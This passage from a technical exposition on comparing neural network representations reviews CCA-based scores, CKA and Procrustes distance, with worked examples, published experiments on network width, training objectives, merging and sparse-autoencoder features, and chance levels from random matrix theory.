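Raghu and colleagues trained the same convolutional architecture on CIFAR-10 from two random initializations and compared the resulting networks with SVCCA. The layers nearest the input and the output were similar, while the middle layers differed more. They also used the Fourier shortcut to compare a convolutional network with a residual network. The lower layers were similar, but the similarity decreased with depth.

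Agreement near the input and output is easy to explain, since both networks receive the same pixels and have to produce the same labels. The middle layers are a better test of whether training leads to the same solution. Kornblith and colleagues took the opposite view of these layers, finding clear correspondences between them in separately trained networks using linear CKA. They also found correspondences across architectures, where the extra layers of a deeper network seemed to fit between the layers of a shallower one. CKA revealed a meaningful correspondence between a 10-layer convolutional network and a 14-layer residual network, but mean CCA, SVCCA and PWCCA did not.

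Kornblith and colleagues found that separately trained networks are similar mainly in their largest principal components. In a 64-neuron pooling layer just before the output, they shared only about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes.

Suppose two 64-neuron layers share ten directions perfectly and have nothing else in common. The shared directions have singular values of 10, and the other 54 have singular values of 1. Mean CCA is then 10/64 = 0.16. If each direction is a single neuron, PWCCA is 100/154 = 0.65. Linear CKA is above 0.99. The layers look very different under mean CCA because it counts every direction equally, and nearly identical under CKA because it gives more weight to directions with more variance. Which of these two measures is more suitable depends on whether the 54 weak directions matter to the network, and that can't be determined from a similarity score.

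### Networks that memorise and networks that generalise

Morcos and colleagues asked whether networks that learn a general rule end up more alike than networks that memorise. They trained two groups of five networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10, one group with the true labels and the other with randomly shuffled labels. All five networks in the second group were given the same shuffled labels. These labels were unrelated to the images, so the networks could only memorise them. Both groups reached a training loss close to zero.

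They then averaged each filter's output over all positions in the image and computed PWCCA distances. Each group has five networks, so there are 10 pairs within each group and 25 pairs of one memorising and one generalising network.

In the early layers, pairs of generalising networks, pairs of memorising networks and mixed pairs were all about equally similar. In the later layers, the generalising networks were clearly closer to one another than the memorising networks were, though the distances between them were still well above zero. The memorising networks were no closer to one another than to the generalising networks, even though all five had learned the same labels. A plausible explanation is that there are more ways to memorise a list than to learn a rule that works on new images.

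The output layer was an exception on the training images. Networks within each group had nearly identical outputs there, because every network gave almost exactly the labels it was trained on. On test images, only the generalising networks had similar outputs.

Mean CCA and SVCCA showed the same broad pattern as PWCCA, but mean CCA did not show the generalising networks becoming more similar again in the last two layers. Since PWCCA gives more weight to strong directions, this extra similarity is probably concentrated in them. Morcos and colleagues write that the two unweighted scores overestimate the distances in the early layers. This assumes that PWCCA gives the correct distance between two trained networks, but the correct distance is unknown.

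Cosine and Euclidean distance did not separate the memorising networks from the generalising ones. This is weak evidence against a difference between the groups, because comparing neurons one by one makes little sense across separate training runs. But it means that the evidence for a difference in this experiment comes only from CCA and its variants. That evidence is also limited to ten networks, and the pairs are not independent because each network appears in several of them.

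Another similarity score, CKA, gives some support to the result for the early layers. Kornblith and colleagues used it to compare networks trained on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten. The early layers were similar across the two datasets, but the later layers were not. Untrained networks were much less similar to the trained ones, so the architecture alone doesn't explain the similarity in the early layers.

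### Wider networks are more alike

Morcos and colleagues next varied the width of the network. Their default network had eleven convolutional layers, with 64 filters in the first and 512 in the last. They multiplied the size of every layer by one of 13 factors (0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25, 1.5, 1.75, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7) and trained five networks at each width. The last layer ranged from 128 to 3,584 filters. To avoid comparing layers of different sizes, they took a random sample of 128 filters from each network's last layer, which was the whole layer in the narrowest networks.

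Wider networks were much more alike, with the average PWCCA distance falling from about 0.47 to about 0.28 as width increased. In untrained networks, it fell only from about 0.67 to 0.63 and levelled off at around 1,000 filters, so most of the effect comes from training. Morcos and colleagues point out that any effect of sampling should work against their finding, because sampling discards more of a wide layer than of a narrow one.

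They offer two possible explanations. One is the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network trains well because it is likely to contain a small sub-network with lucky starting weights. If so, wide networks might be alike because they are more likely to contain the same lucky sub-network. The result is compatible with this idea but doesn't test it, because a similarity score can't identify a shared sub-network.

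The other explanation, from the theory of very wide networks, does not fit these results. In that theory, neurons behave like random draws from a single distribution over functions, called a Gaussian process. As the number of draws grew, two layers would come to span the same functions, and the CCA distance between them would fall to zero. But the same reasoning applies to untrained networks, where the distance hardly fell. The comparison also used 128 filters at every width, so wider layers did not add draws, and something about training wide networks must make their filters more alike.

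Kornblith and colleagues confirmed the effect of width with CKA, using ten networks and the CIFAR-10 test images. Similarity rose towards 1 as layers became wider, and early layers approached 1 at smaller widths than later ones. Networks were generally more similar to others of their own width than to the widest networks in the study. Of the PWCCA paper's three main findings about separately trained networks, the effect of width has the most direct support from another similarity score, although both studies used small image classifiers trained on the same dataset.

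Across pairs of networks, Morcos and colleagues found a correlation of −0.96 between PWCCA distance and test accuracy. Because the distance can be computed from training images alone, they suggested that it might predict accuracy on new images without a validation set. But wider networks were both more accurate and more alike, so width alone could produce this correlation. They do not report whether the distance predicts accuracy among networks of the same width, which would be a better test.

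### Learning rates and clusters of solutions

In their largest comparison, Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10, using different random starts and learning rates. They computed the CCA distance between the eighth layers of every pair. The networks fell into five clusters that corresponded to the learning rates, with one cluster far from the other four. All the networks had reached a similar training loss, and many had similar test accuracy, so two networks can be far apart by CCA and still perform about equally well.

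The clusters also matched the results of an earlier experiment on the same networks, which measured how well each network performed as more and more of its filters were deleted. When Morcos and colleagues plotted this robustness against each network's generalisation error, they saw almost exactly the same five groups.

This is good evidence that the clusters are not an artefact of CCA, because deleting filters involves no search for matching directions. It is weaker evidence that training has five distinct kinds of outcome. The number of clusters may reflect which learning rates Morcos and colleagues tried, and rates in between might have produced networks that fall between the clusters. They say they don't know which properties of the networks set the clusters apart.

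### Training objectives in language models

Networks can also differ in what they learn to predict. In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) trained separate Transformers to translate sentences, to predict the next word, and to fill in words that had been hidden or replaced (masked language modelling). The data, architecture and starting weights were the same for all three objectives. They compared the networks layer by layer with PWCCA, using more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from 5,000 sentences.

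Networks trained on different objectives differed much more than networks trained on the same objective from different random starts, which show how much distance chance alone produces. The translation and masked-word networks were closer to each other than to the next-word network. Voita and colleagues give two possible reasons. The next-word network sees only the preceding words, while the other two see the whole sentence. It also has to represent the next word, while the others have to translate or reconstruct the current one.

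These distances compare each layer only with the layer at the same depth, so two networks that computed the same thing would look different if one did so a layer earlier. Voita and colleagues used estimates of mutual information to support their wider account of how information moves through the layers, but they used PWCCA to measure the distances between objectives.

Some later work compares selected neurons instead of whole layers. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) applies CCA to chosen neurons in pairs of language models and mainly reports the first canonical correlation. It repeats the calculation on random neurons as a baseline, which is essential because the first canonical correlation may be high even between unrelated neurons. The paper takes absolute values of the correlations for the random neurons but not for the chosen ones, which can only raise the baseline and so makes the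 comparison stricter.

### Using CCA to merge networks

If two networks share most of their important directions, it should be possible to align those directions and merge the networks into one. Directly averaging the weights of two separately trained networks produces a network that performs badly, because their neurons don't line up. Most earlier methods first reorder the neurons of one network to match the other. *Harmony in Diversity* (Horoi, Orozco Camacho and colleagues, 2024) introduced CCA Merge, which uses weighted sums of neurons instead.

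The matrices P_X and P_Y turn the first network's activations X and the second network's activations Y into canonical variables. The matrix T = P_Y P_X⁻¹ then maps the second network's activations to its canonical variables, and those to the first network's coordinates. CCA Merge applies T to the second network's layer, applies the inverse of T to the weights that follow, and averages the two networks' weights.

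In the running example, T changes nothing because the neurons of the two layers already line up. Averaging the layers gives the neurons 10·e1 and 0.8·e2 + 0.4·e3. The shared dog–cat neuron is unchanged, and the weak second neuron is a mix of the two layers' second neurons.

Unlike reordering, the method's general linear map can change the function that the second network computes, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. The transformation can therefore damage the network before the averaging begins. The accuracies below, in per cent, show that the benefit of better alignment usually outweighed this damage. Horoi and colleagues trained the VGG networks on CIFAR-10 and the residual networks (ResNet) on CIFAR-100. The wide versions have eight times as many neurons per layer.

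| | VGG | VGG, wide | ResNet | ResNet, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original networks, average | 87 | 88 | 69 | 79 |
| Weights averaged without alignment | 11 | 10 | 2 | 14 |
| Best other merging method | 55 | 74 | 29 | 74 |
| CCA Merge | 83 | 84 | 32 | 75 |

CCA Merge also worked better than the other methods for merging larger groups of networks. Its accuracy dropped by less than 3 percentage points when merging five VGG networks instead of two, while the other methods fell below 20% accuracy with more than three. But CCA Merge did worse than a method called ZipIt! when Horoi and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of the classes. CCA Merge reached 47% accuracy, and ZipIt!, which can also combine neurons within the same network, reached 55%.

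These results are stronger evidence of shared structure than a similarity score, because a merged network would fail if the matched directions played different roles in the two originals. The shared structure has limits, since merging two narrow ResNets reduced their accuracy by more than half. The wide ResNets merged far better, even with methods that don't use CCA. This fits the finding that wider networks are more alike, though wide networks may also lose less accuracy from averaging because they have more neurons than they need.

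*Representation Selection via Cross-Model Agreement using Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2026) also applies the canonical directions, using them to align and select representations from existing models without further training.

### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to reconstruct a layer's activations from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers use these features because they are often easier to interpret than neurons. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) used SVCCA to test whether the features of different language models are arranged in similar ways.

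Each row of the matrix is now a feature instead of an input, and it contains the weights with which that feature contributes to the layer. Features in two models have no natural order, so Lan and colleagues first paired each feature with the one in the other model whose activations correlated with it most on the same text. They discarded features that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs with no top word in common, and pairs in which several features shared a partner. This typically left about 20% of the pairs.

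The SVCCA score for autoencoder features from middle layers of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, was 0.70. Pairing the same features at random gave 0.009. Scores were also very low when one of the autoencoders had been trained on a language model with random weights, so the similarity doesn't come from the text alone. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares the distances between features in one model with the corresponding distances in the other, gave only 0.195 for the Gemma models.

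The random scores suggest a reason for this gap. Lan and colleagues also compared smaller groups of features related to one concept, in two Pythia models. For two unrelated lists of m numbers, the average size of the correlation is about 0.8/√m, which the last column gives for each group:

| Concept | Feature pairs (m) | SVCCA | SVCCA, random pairs | 0.8/√m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
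| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

The last two columns are almost identical, as we would expect if SVCCA had kept only one direction from each model. With many directions, the random scores would have been much higher, because CCA would have had more weights to fit to the same few rows. If SVCCA did keep only one, the score of 0.83 means that the emotion features line up along one leading direction. That is still far above chance, but a much weaker result than similarity between two whole feature spaces. RSA uses all the directions, so it should give lower scores.

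The scores also depend on the autoencoders. Lan and colleagues trained pairs of autoencoders on the same language model from different random seeds. On a one-layer model, the SVCCA score was 0.94 after filtering. On Pythia-70M, where they used relatively little training data, corresponding layers averaged only 0.376. A low score between two language models could therefore come from the autoencoders rather than the models.

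*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) found that 91.8% of individual features reappeared under a different seed in autoencoders with 512 features, 87.0% in those with 4,096 and 54.5% in those with 32,768, although the largest also allowed twice as many features to be active at once. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), Gerasimov and colleagues found that features that rarely match across seeds are concentrated in subspaces that do recur. They suggest that the autoencoders find the same subspace but describe it with different directions. If so, matching features one by one would underestimate the agreement, for the same reason that matching single neurons does.

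## What is lost by ignoring every invertible linear map

Because CCA ignores every invertible linear map, a direction that two layers share counts equally whether it carries 99% or 1% of a layer's variance. Whether this is a strength or a weakness depends on how well a direction's variance reflects its importance to the network.

### The next layer can undo the map

The usual argument for the invariance starts from the next layer, which multiplies the activations X by its weights W. Suppose we replace X by XA and W by A⁻¹W, where A is an invertible matrix. Then (XA)(A⁻¹W) = XW, so the next layer computes the same totals and the network gives the same answers. In the running example, we could multiply the day–night neuron by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10. A score that changes when we do this is measuring something that doesn't affect the network's function.

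To measure how much linear CKA changes when neurons are rescaled, Armenta multiplied every neuron in three ImageNet classifiers by a random factor between 0 and 2, adjusting the weights so that each network still computed exactly the same function. Linear CKA between the original and rescaled versions of the last hidden layer was 0.90 to 0.94, where mean CCA would be 1. This error is modest, since pairs of different architectures scored only 0.36 to 0.54.

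However, this argument has a gap, because a network may be unable to produce XA. Many networks use the ReLU nonlinearity, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so no ReLU layer can output a mixture of neurons that is sometimes negative. Armenta cites a result by Phuong and Lampert (2020) that, in ReLU networks whose layers never get wider from input to output, the changes that preserve the function are permutations and positive rescalings of neurons. CCA ignores far more changes than these. Linear CKA ignores rotations, which are not among these changes, but it is affected by rescaling single neurons, even when the rescaling is positive and can preserve the function.

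No score can ignore both rotations and the rescaling of single neurons without ignoring every invertible linear map. As Kornblith and colleagues point out, this is because the SVD splits any such map into a rotation, a rescaling and another rotation.

### Linear identifiability

For one layer, there is a stronger argument. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, studied models that compute the probability of an output y for an input x as

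p(y | x) = exp(f(x)ᵀg(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)ᵀg(y′))

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y′. Here f(x) is the model's last representation of the input, a list of M numbers, and g(y) is a vector of the same length for each output. Many classifiers have this form, and so do language models such as GPT-2, where the outputs are the possible next tokens.

Roeder and colleagues prove that if two such models give the same probabilities for every input, their last representations are equal up to an invertible linear map. The proof is short. For any two outputs a and b, the denominators cancel in the ratio of their probabilities, which leaves

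log [p(a | x) / p(b | x)] = (g(a) − g(b))ᵀf(x)

If a second model with functions f′ and g′ gives the same probabilities, the right-hand side must be the same for both. Now take M pairs of outputs and put the differences g(a) − g(b) into the columns of a matrix L, and the second model's differences into L′. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x) for every x, and so

f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀf(x)

The output probabilities therefore determine the last representation only up to an invertible linear map, because any such map applied to f can be cancelled in g. For this layer, CCA ignores exactly the differences that the model's outputs don't determine.

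The proof needs L and L′ to be invertible, which Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. It requires at least M + 1 possible outputs. GPT-2 meets this requirement easily, with about 50,000 tokens. A CIFAR-10 classifier has only ten classes, which give at most nine independent differences, so the theorem doesn't cover a last layer of 64 or 512 neurons. Many of the comparisons in earlier sections used such networks. The theorem also doesn't cover layers before the last one.

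Roeder and colleagues tested how closely trained networks approach this ideal. In a simulation with 18 classes and two-dimensional representations, the mean CCA between two networks rose to its maximum during training. In a model that learned to match the top and bottom halves of CIFAR-10 images, linear similarity increased with training time, the amount of data and the number of hidden units (from 64 to 8,192).

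They also compared GPT-2 models of four sizes on about 2,000 sentences, using SVCCA with 16 to 768 components. The last layers were more alike across models than any of the three earlier layers they tried. This agrees with the theory but doesn't test it strictly, since the four models have representations of different sizes and give different predictions.

### When the outputs are only nearly equal

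Separately trained models never give exactly equal probabilities, so the theorem is useful in practice only if nearly equal probabilities imply nearly equivalent representations. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that whether they do depends on how we measure the closeness of the probabilities. They showed that under the usual measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which training with the standard loss reduces, two models can be as close as we like and still have representations that no linear map can align.

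In two dimensions, the construction by Nielsen and colleagues places the output vectors g(y) of several classes around a circle, with the inputs of each class near that class's vector. A second model uses the same circle with the classes in a different order. If the vectors are long, both models give the correct class almost all of the probability, so the KL divergence between them is close to zero. But an invertible linear map can only rotate, stretch or flip the circle, so it can't put the classes in a new order. As the vectors were lengthened in a simulation, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while mean CCA never rose above 0.001.

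Something similar happened in two trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with two-dimensional representations. In one network, the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in the other, between the automobiles and the horses. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but mean CCA was only 0.55, so equally good networks can have different representations. The networks' predictions also differed, with a KL divergence of about 1.1, so this pair doesn't show that representations can differ when predictions are nearly identical. Two dimensions are also an extreme case, because they force ten classes into a ring where each has only two neighbours.

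The construction works because KL divergence gives little weight to improbable outputs. If the probability a model assigns to "spaceship" for a photograph of a cat changes from one in a million to one in a billion, the divergence barely changes, but the photograph's position in the representation does. Nielsen and colleagues therefore defined a distance based on the variance of differences in log-probability. If this distance is at most ε, a measure of dissimilarity related to CCA is at most 2Mε.

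That guarantee is weak for real networks. The dissimilarity is at most about 1, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.00065 for a representation of 768 numbers. For the CIFAR-10 pair, with M = 2, the distance had to be below 0.25 but was 1.55. In synthetic experiments, wider networks had smaller distances and more similar representations, which fits the earlier finding that wide networks are more alike.

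In a follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) used a simpler distance, the root mean squared difference between two models' logits. They proved that a small logit distance guarantees a high mean CCA between the models' last representations, but the guarantee weakens as the logits vary less along the weakest of their M directions. We should expect this because mean CCA counts all directions equally. In the running example, layers X and Y differ by only 9% of the size of X, yet their mean CCA is 0.8 because the whole difference lies in the weak direction.

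The follow-up also shows how little KL divergence guarantees. If every output has a probability of at least τ in both models, then

(logit distance)² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) · KL

With 50,000 possible tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so the factor in front of the KL divergence is at least 23 million. This matters for distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to imitate a larger "teacher". Students usually learn by minimising KL divergence, so they can match the teacher's predictions without acquiring its representation. In experiments on synthetic data and images, students that learned by matching the teacher's logits instead had a higher mean CCA with the teacher. They also preserved more of the concepts that a linear classifier could read from the teacher's last layer.

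### CCA as agreement between linear readouts

Identifiability applies only to the last representation. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, give an interpretation of CCA that works for any layer. Suppose we want to read some target pattern z from a layer, such as "is this a dog?", using a weighted sum of its neurons. We choose the weights w to maximise

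zᵀXw/n − ½ wᵀGw

The first term rewards agreement with the target, and the second is a penalty that keeps the readout from growing without limit. We do the same for layer Y and take the dot product of the two readouts. Harvey and colleagues average this product over random targets whose values on different inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, then normalise the result so that a layer scores 1 with itself.

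If G is the layer's covariance matrix, the penalty is on the variance of the readout, and the average is mean squared CCA for layers of equal size. If G is the identity matrix, the penalty is on the size of the weights, and the average is linear CKA. The two scores therefore measure the same kind of agreement and differ only in the penalty.

In the running example, let the target be e1 + e2, an equal mix of the dog–cat and day–night patterns. The readout from X is exactly e1 + e2 under the CCA penalty, but proportional to 100·e1 + e2 under the CKA penalty, which discourages the large weights needed to pick up the weak day–night neuron. So a high CCA score means that two layers support similar linear readouts when large weights are not penalized. In practice, large weights may be undesirable because they also amplify noise, as in the earlier example of the shrunken neuron.

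The average also hides disagreement on particular targets. For X and Y the average is 0.68, but their CCA readouts for the target e2 − 2·e3 correlate at −0.6. The readout is e2 from X and −0.6·e2 − 0.8·e3 from Y. Harvey and colleagues suggest also computing the best and worst cases, or choosing targets that matter for the question being studied.

Readouts from two networks can also agree when the networks work by different mechanisms. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) makes this point about CKA and similar scores in neuroscience, citing experiments by Avitan and Golan (2025) in which the model with the best linear readout was often not the one that had generated the data.

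### Why the size of a direction can matter

Kornblith and colleagues make the main argument against linear invariance, which is that training is sensitive to scale. Suppose the next layer is linear and learns by gradient descent on the squared error. Each step multiplies the remaining error along the i-th principal component of X by 1 − ηλᵢ, where η is the step size and λᵢ is the squared singular value of that component. In the running example, λ₁ = 100 and λ₂ = 1. With η = 0.005, the dog–cat error halves at every step, while the day–night error shrinks by 0.5%. After ten steps, 0.1% of the dog–cat error and 95% of the day–night error remain.

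Whitening X would make the next layer learn both patterns at the same speed, although it leaves every CCA score unchanged. Rotating X would not change how fast the layer learns either pattern. Kornblith and colleagues note that in deeper networks whose starting weights have no preferred direction, rotating the activations likewise leaves the distribution of training runs unchanged, but a general linear map does not. They take this as a reason to ignore rotations but no broader class of linear maps. The popularity of batch normalisation as an aid to training is further evidence that scale affects learning.

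This argument is about layers that are still learning. In a trained network, the next layer has already adapted its weights to the scale of its inputs, so the argument that the next layer can undo the map applies again.

A second argument is that scale is consistent between networks. As described earlier, separately trained networks are alike mainly in their largest principal components. The distances between images' activations depend mostly on these components, so they are similar across networks too. These distances are also useful. Style transfer relies on them to repaint a photograph in the style of a painting.

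Consistency does not prove that large directions contribute more to the network's computation. Harvey and colleagues cite research by Lampinen and colleagues in which the geometry of a representation depended on incidental factors, such as the order in which a network learned several tasks. Two networks trained on the same data with the same procedure could share large components partly because they learned the same things first. Small directions can also be essential, since removing low-variance directions in the GPT-2 experiment described earlier badly damaged the model's predictions.

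Kornblith and colleagues also found that the attention and feed-forward parts of Transformers produced features of different scales, a difference that CCA did not capture. The invariance also makes the score uninformative for layers with at least as many neurons as inputs, as the next section explains.

### A match in the large direction or the small one

Layers X and Y share their strong neuron and differ in their weak one. We can build a layer Y′ that does the opposite, with the neurons 10·(0.6·e1 + 0.8·e3) and e2. It shares the day–night neuron with X exactly, but its strong neuron correlates with the dog–cat pattern at only 0.6:

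| Input | X | Y | Y′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, by day | 5, 0.5 | 5, 0.7 | 7, 0.5 |
| Dog, by night | 5, −0.5 | 5, −0.7 | −1, −0.5 |
| Cat, by day | −5, 0.5 | −5, −0.1 | −7, 0.5 |
| Cat, by night | −5, −0.5 | −5, 0.1 | 1, −0.5 |

In X and Y, the two dogs are close together and far from both cats. In Y′, the dog by night is 2 units from the cat by night and 8.1 from the other dog. A search for similar photographs using these layers would return much the same results for X and Y, but quite different ones for Y′.

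CCA gives both comparisons the same score, because the canonical correlations are 1 and 0.6 in each:

| Score | X and Y | X and Y′ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Mean squared CCA | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| SVCCA, squared rule | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| SVCCA, unsquared rule | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| PWCCA | 0.964 | 0.636 |
| R², predicting X from the other layer | 0.994 | 0.366 |
| Linear CKA | 0.9999 | 0.360 |
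| Procrustes distance, after scaling to norm 1 | 0.089 | 0.890 |

SVCCA separates the two cases only if its truncation removes the weak direction. PWCCA, R² and linear CKA all separate them, but R² and linear CKA do so more sharply because they weight directions by their squared sizes.

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) describes a case in which two layers have the same singular vectors but different singular values. Both layers contain the same patterns over the inputs, but at different strengths. Every canonical correlation is 1, so the distance is zero under mean CCA, mean squared CCA and PWCCA, however much the singular values differ.

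Mean CCA and PWCCA are both 1 between X and a layer with the neurons e1 and 10·e2, which mostly encodes day and night. Linear CKA is 0.02. SVCCA under the squared rule is 0, because it keeps only the dog–cat direction of X and the day–night direction of the other layer. By the identifiability argument, these could be the last representations of two models with identical outputs, provided that the vectors g(y) compensate for the scaling. The layers would then be interchangeable for prediction but differ greatly in which photographs they represent as similar, so both 1 and 0.02 are defensible scores.

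### Linear CKA errs in the other direction

Linear CKA weights each pair of components by the product of their variances, so the largest components can determine almost all of the score. If we delete the day–night neuron from X, the linear CKA between the original and the remainder is 0.99995, even though the remainder contains no information about day and night.

The effect is more serious when there are many weak directions. Suppose two layers share one direction with a singular value of 10, and each has another 100 directions with singular values of 1 that are unrelated to the other layer. The shared direction carries half the variance of each layer. R² matches this share at 0.5, but linear CKA is much higher, at 0.99, and mean CCA is much lower, at 0.01.

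Ding and colleagues found this problem in BERT, a Transformer language model. They deleted principal components from its last layer, starting with the smallest, and compared the result with the original layer. The CKA distance did not exceed the typical distance between two BERT models with different random starts until they had deleted 97% of the components. By then, the accuracy of a linear classifier that used this layer to judge the sentiment of film reviews had dropped from 80% to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

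Orthogonal Procrustes distance lies between the two extremes. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) explains the difference using the singular values of the cross-covariance between the layers. CKA adds up their squares, while Procrustes adds up the values themselves, so large components dominate Procrustes less. In the example with 100 weak directions, the Procrustes distance after scaling is 1.0, on a scale where unrelated layers are 1.41 apart.

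Harvey and colleagues prove that a small Procrustes distance implies a small average difference between readouts when both use the same penalty. The reverse holds only if the difference between the layers is concentrated in a few dimensions. *Contravariance Theory* shows that a linear CKA close enough to 1 implies a small Procrustes distance after rescaling, but the example shows that 0.99 may not be close enough.

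### Which question suits which invariance

Ignoring every invertible linear map makes sense when the layer is followed by another linear map that can adapt to it freely. This holds when we ask whether two language models with similar predictions have equivalent last layers, or whether a linear classifier could find the same concepts in a student as in its teacher. It also holds when we plan to connect two networks through a trained linear layer, if there is enough data to fit that layer and little noise in the low-variance directions.

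If the distances between inputs matter, the score should ignore only rotations and overall scale. Searching for similar images and clustering both depend on these distances, as does the order in which a new layer would learn features from the activations. Linear CKA is suitable if only the largest components matter, and Procrustes distance is suitable if the moderate ones matter too.

Some questions about two representations are asymmetric, such as whether Y contains most of what X represents. For this we can use the R² of predicting X from Y by linear regression, which stays the same under any invertible linear map of Y but can change under one of X.

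Answering a question about a particular task doesn't require any of these general scores. For telling dogs from cats, the best readout from Y matches the dog–cat pattern perfectly, while the best readout from Y′ has a correlation of only 0.6 with it. For telling day from night, Y′ gives the perfect readout and Y gives 0.6, although the day–night pattern carries only 1% of the variance in X.

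## Why too few inputs make unrelated layers look alike

CCA chooses its weights to maximize the correlations on the inputs it has, so it also picks up correlations that arose by chance. This hardly mattered for Hotelling's school tests, which had two variables in each set and 140 pupils. But a network layer can have hundreds or thousands of neurons, and with too few inputs, CCA can find strong correlations between unrelated layers.

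The running example already has this problem, since with only four photographs its first canonical correlation had to be 1. For two random planes, the second squared correlation averages 1/3, which gives an expected mean squared CCA of (1 + 1/3)/2 = 0.67. Layers X and Y score 0.68, so with four photographs their score is no evidence that they are related.

### The chance level of mean squared CCA

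Suppose layer Y consists of p2 neurons that output independent random numbers from a normal distribution, and layer X has p1 ≤ p2 neurons. Kornblith and colleagues write mean squared CCA as the overlap between orthonormal bases of the two layers:

mean squared CCA = ‖Q_YᵀQ_X‖² / p1

Let q be one column of Q_X. It has length 1 and lies in the space of centred patterns, which has n − 1 dimensions. Choose perpendicular axes for this space so that the first p2 of them span Y's subspace. The squares of q's n − 1 coordinates add up to 1. Because Y's subspace has a random orientation, no coordinate is larger on average than any other, so each square averages 1/(n − 1). The p2 squares that belong to Y's subspace therefore add up to p2/(n − 1) on average. The same holds for every column of Q_X, so

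expected mean squared CCA = p2/(n − 1)

as long as p2 is at most n − 1. Only the width of the larger layer counts. A layer of 10 neurons has the same chance level against a layer of 512 as another layer of 512 would.

The formula also applies to two real layers after the rows of Y are randomly shuffled so that they no longer correspond to the rows of X. For any two centred vectors of length 1, the squared dot product averages exactly 1/(n − 1) over all reorderings of one of them. If no neuron is an exact weighted sum of others, the average score of the shuffled layers is therefore p2/(n − 1), whatever the distribution of their activations.

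For two unrelated layers with 512 neurons each, the chance levels are:

| Inputs | Mean squared CCA | Mean CCA | Largest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| 2,000 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1 |
| 513 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Mean CCA has the higher chance level because it doesn't square the correlations, and squaring shrinks small ones most. The figure of 0.19 matches the random baseline in the SVCCA tutorial's example, which used 500 neurons and 10,000 images.

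### Wachter's law for the largest correlation

The last two columns of the table come from random matrix theory. Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2024), in *Canonical Correlation Analysis*, review what statisticians know about independent data sets. If both layers are Gaussian and p1 + p2 ≤ n, the squared canonical correlations x1 > x2 > ... have a probability density proportional to

Πᵢ<ⱼ (xᵢ − xⱼ) · Πᵢ xᵢ^((p2 − p1 − 1)/2) · (1 − xᵢ)^((n − p1 − p2 − 1)/2)

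The first product is close to zero when two of the values are close together. Hundreds of correlations therefore can't all be near zero, and they spread out over a wide range. The formula doesn't contain the covariances within either layer, so one chance level applies to all Gaussian layers of the same size, which is a benefit of CCA's invariance.

Wachter showed in 1980 that, for large layers, the squared correlations fill an interval. Its upper end is

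λ₊ = (√(c_Y(1 − c_X)) + √(c_X(1 − c_Y)))²

where c_X = p1/n and c_Y = p2/n. The largest canonical correlation approaches √λ₊, which simplifies to 2√(c(1 − c)) when both layers have the same ratio c. For 512 neurons and 10,000 inputs, c is 0.0512 and the limit is 0.44. For 2,000 inputs, c is 0.256 and the limit is 0.87. (Centring the data replaces n by n − 1, which doesn't change these figures.)

Bykhovskaya and Gorin simulated two independent data sets, one with 100 variables and the other with 150, each with 500 samples. Every true correlation is zero, but Wachter's law predicts sample correlations between 0.12 and 0.86. Bykhovskaya and Gorin call such results a warning to practitioners, because even large sample correlations don't show that two data sets are related.

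Having few inputs also distorts genuine correlations. Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2023), in *High-Dimensional Canonical Correlation Analysis*, analyse data sets that share one direction and are otherwise unrelated. Suppose the true correlation along that direction, the value we would measure with unlimited inputs, is 0.7. For two layers of 512 neurons, their formulas give:

| | 2,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs |
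|---|---|---|
| Largest correlation CCA reports | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Largest correlation by chance | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Angle between the true and estimated canonical variables | 43° | 14° |
| Weakest true correlation that stands out from chance | 0.59 | 0.23 |

With 2,000 inputs, the genuine correlation barely exceeds the chance level, and CCA finds the shared direction only roughly. This error matters for methods that use the canonical variables themselves, such as PWCCA, which calculates its weights from them, and CCA Merge, which uses them to align networks.

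The theory covers only layers that share a few directions, but trained layers may share many. It also assumes that the inputs are nearly independent. Tokens from the same sentence or positions in the same image are not independent, so counting each one as an input makes the chance level look lower than it is.

### When a layer is as wide as the data set

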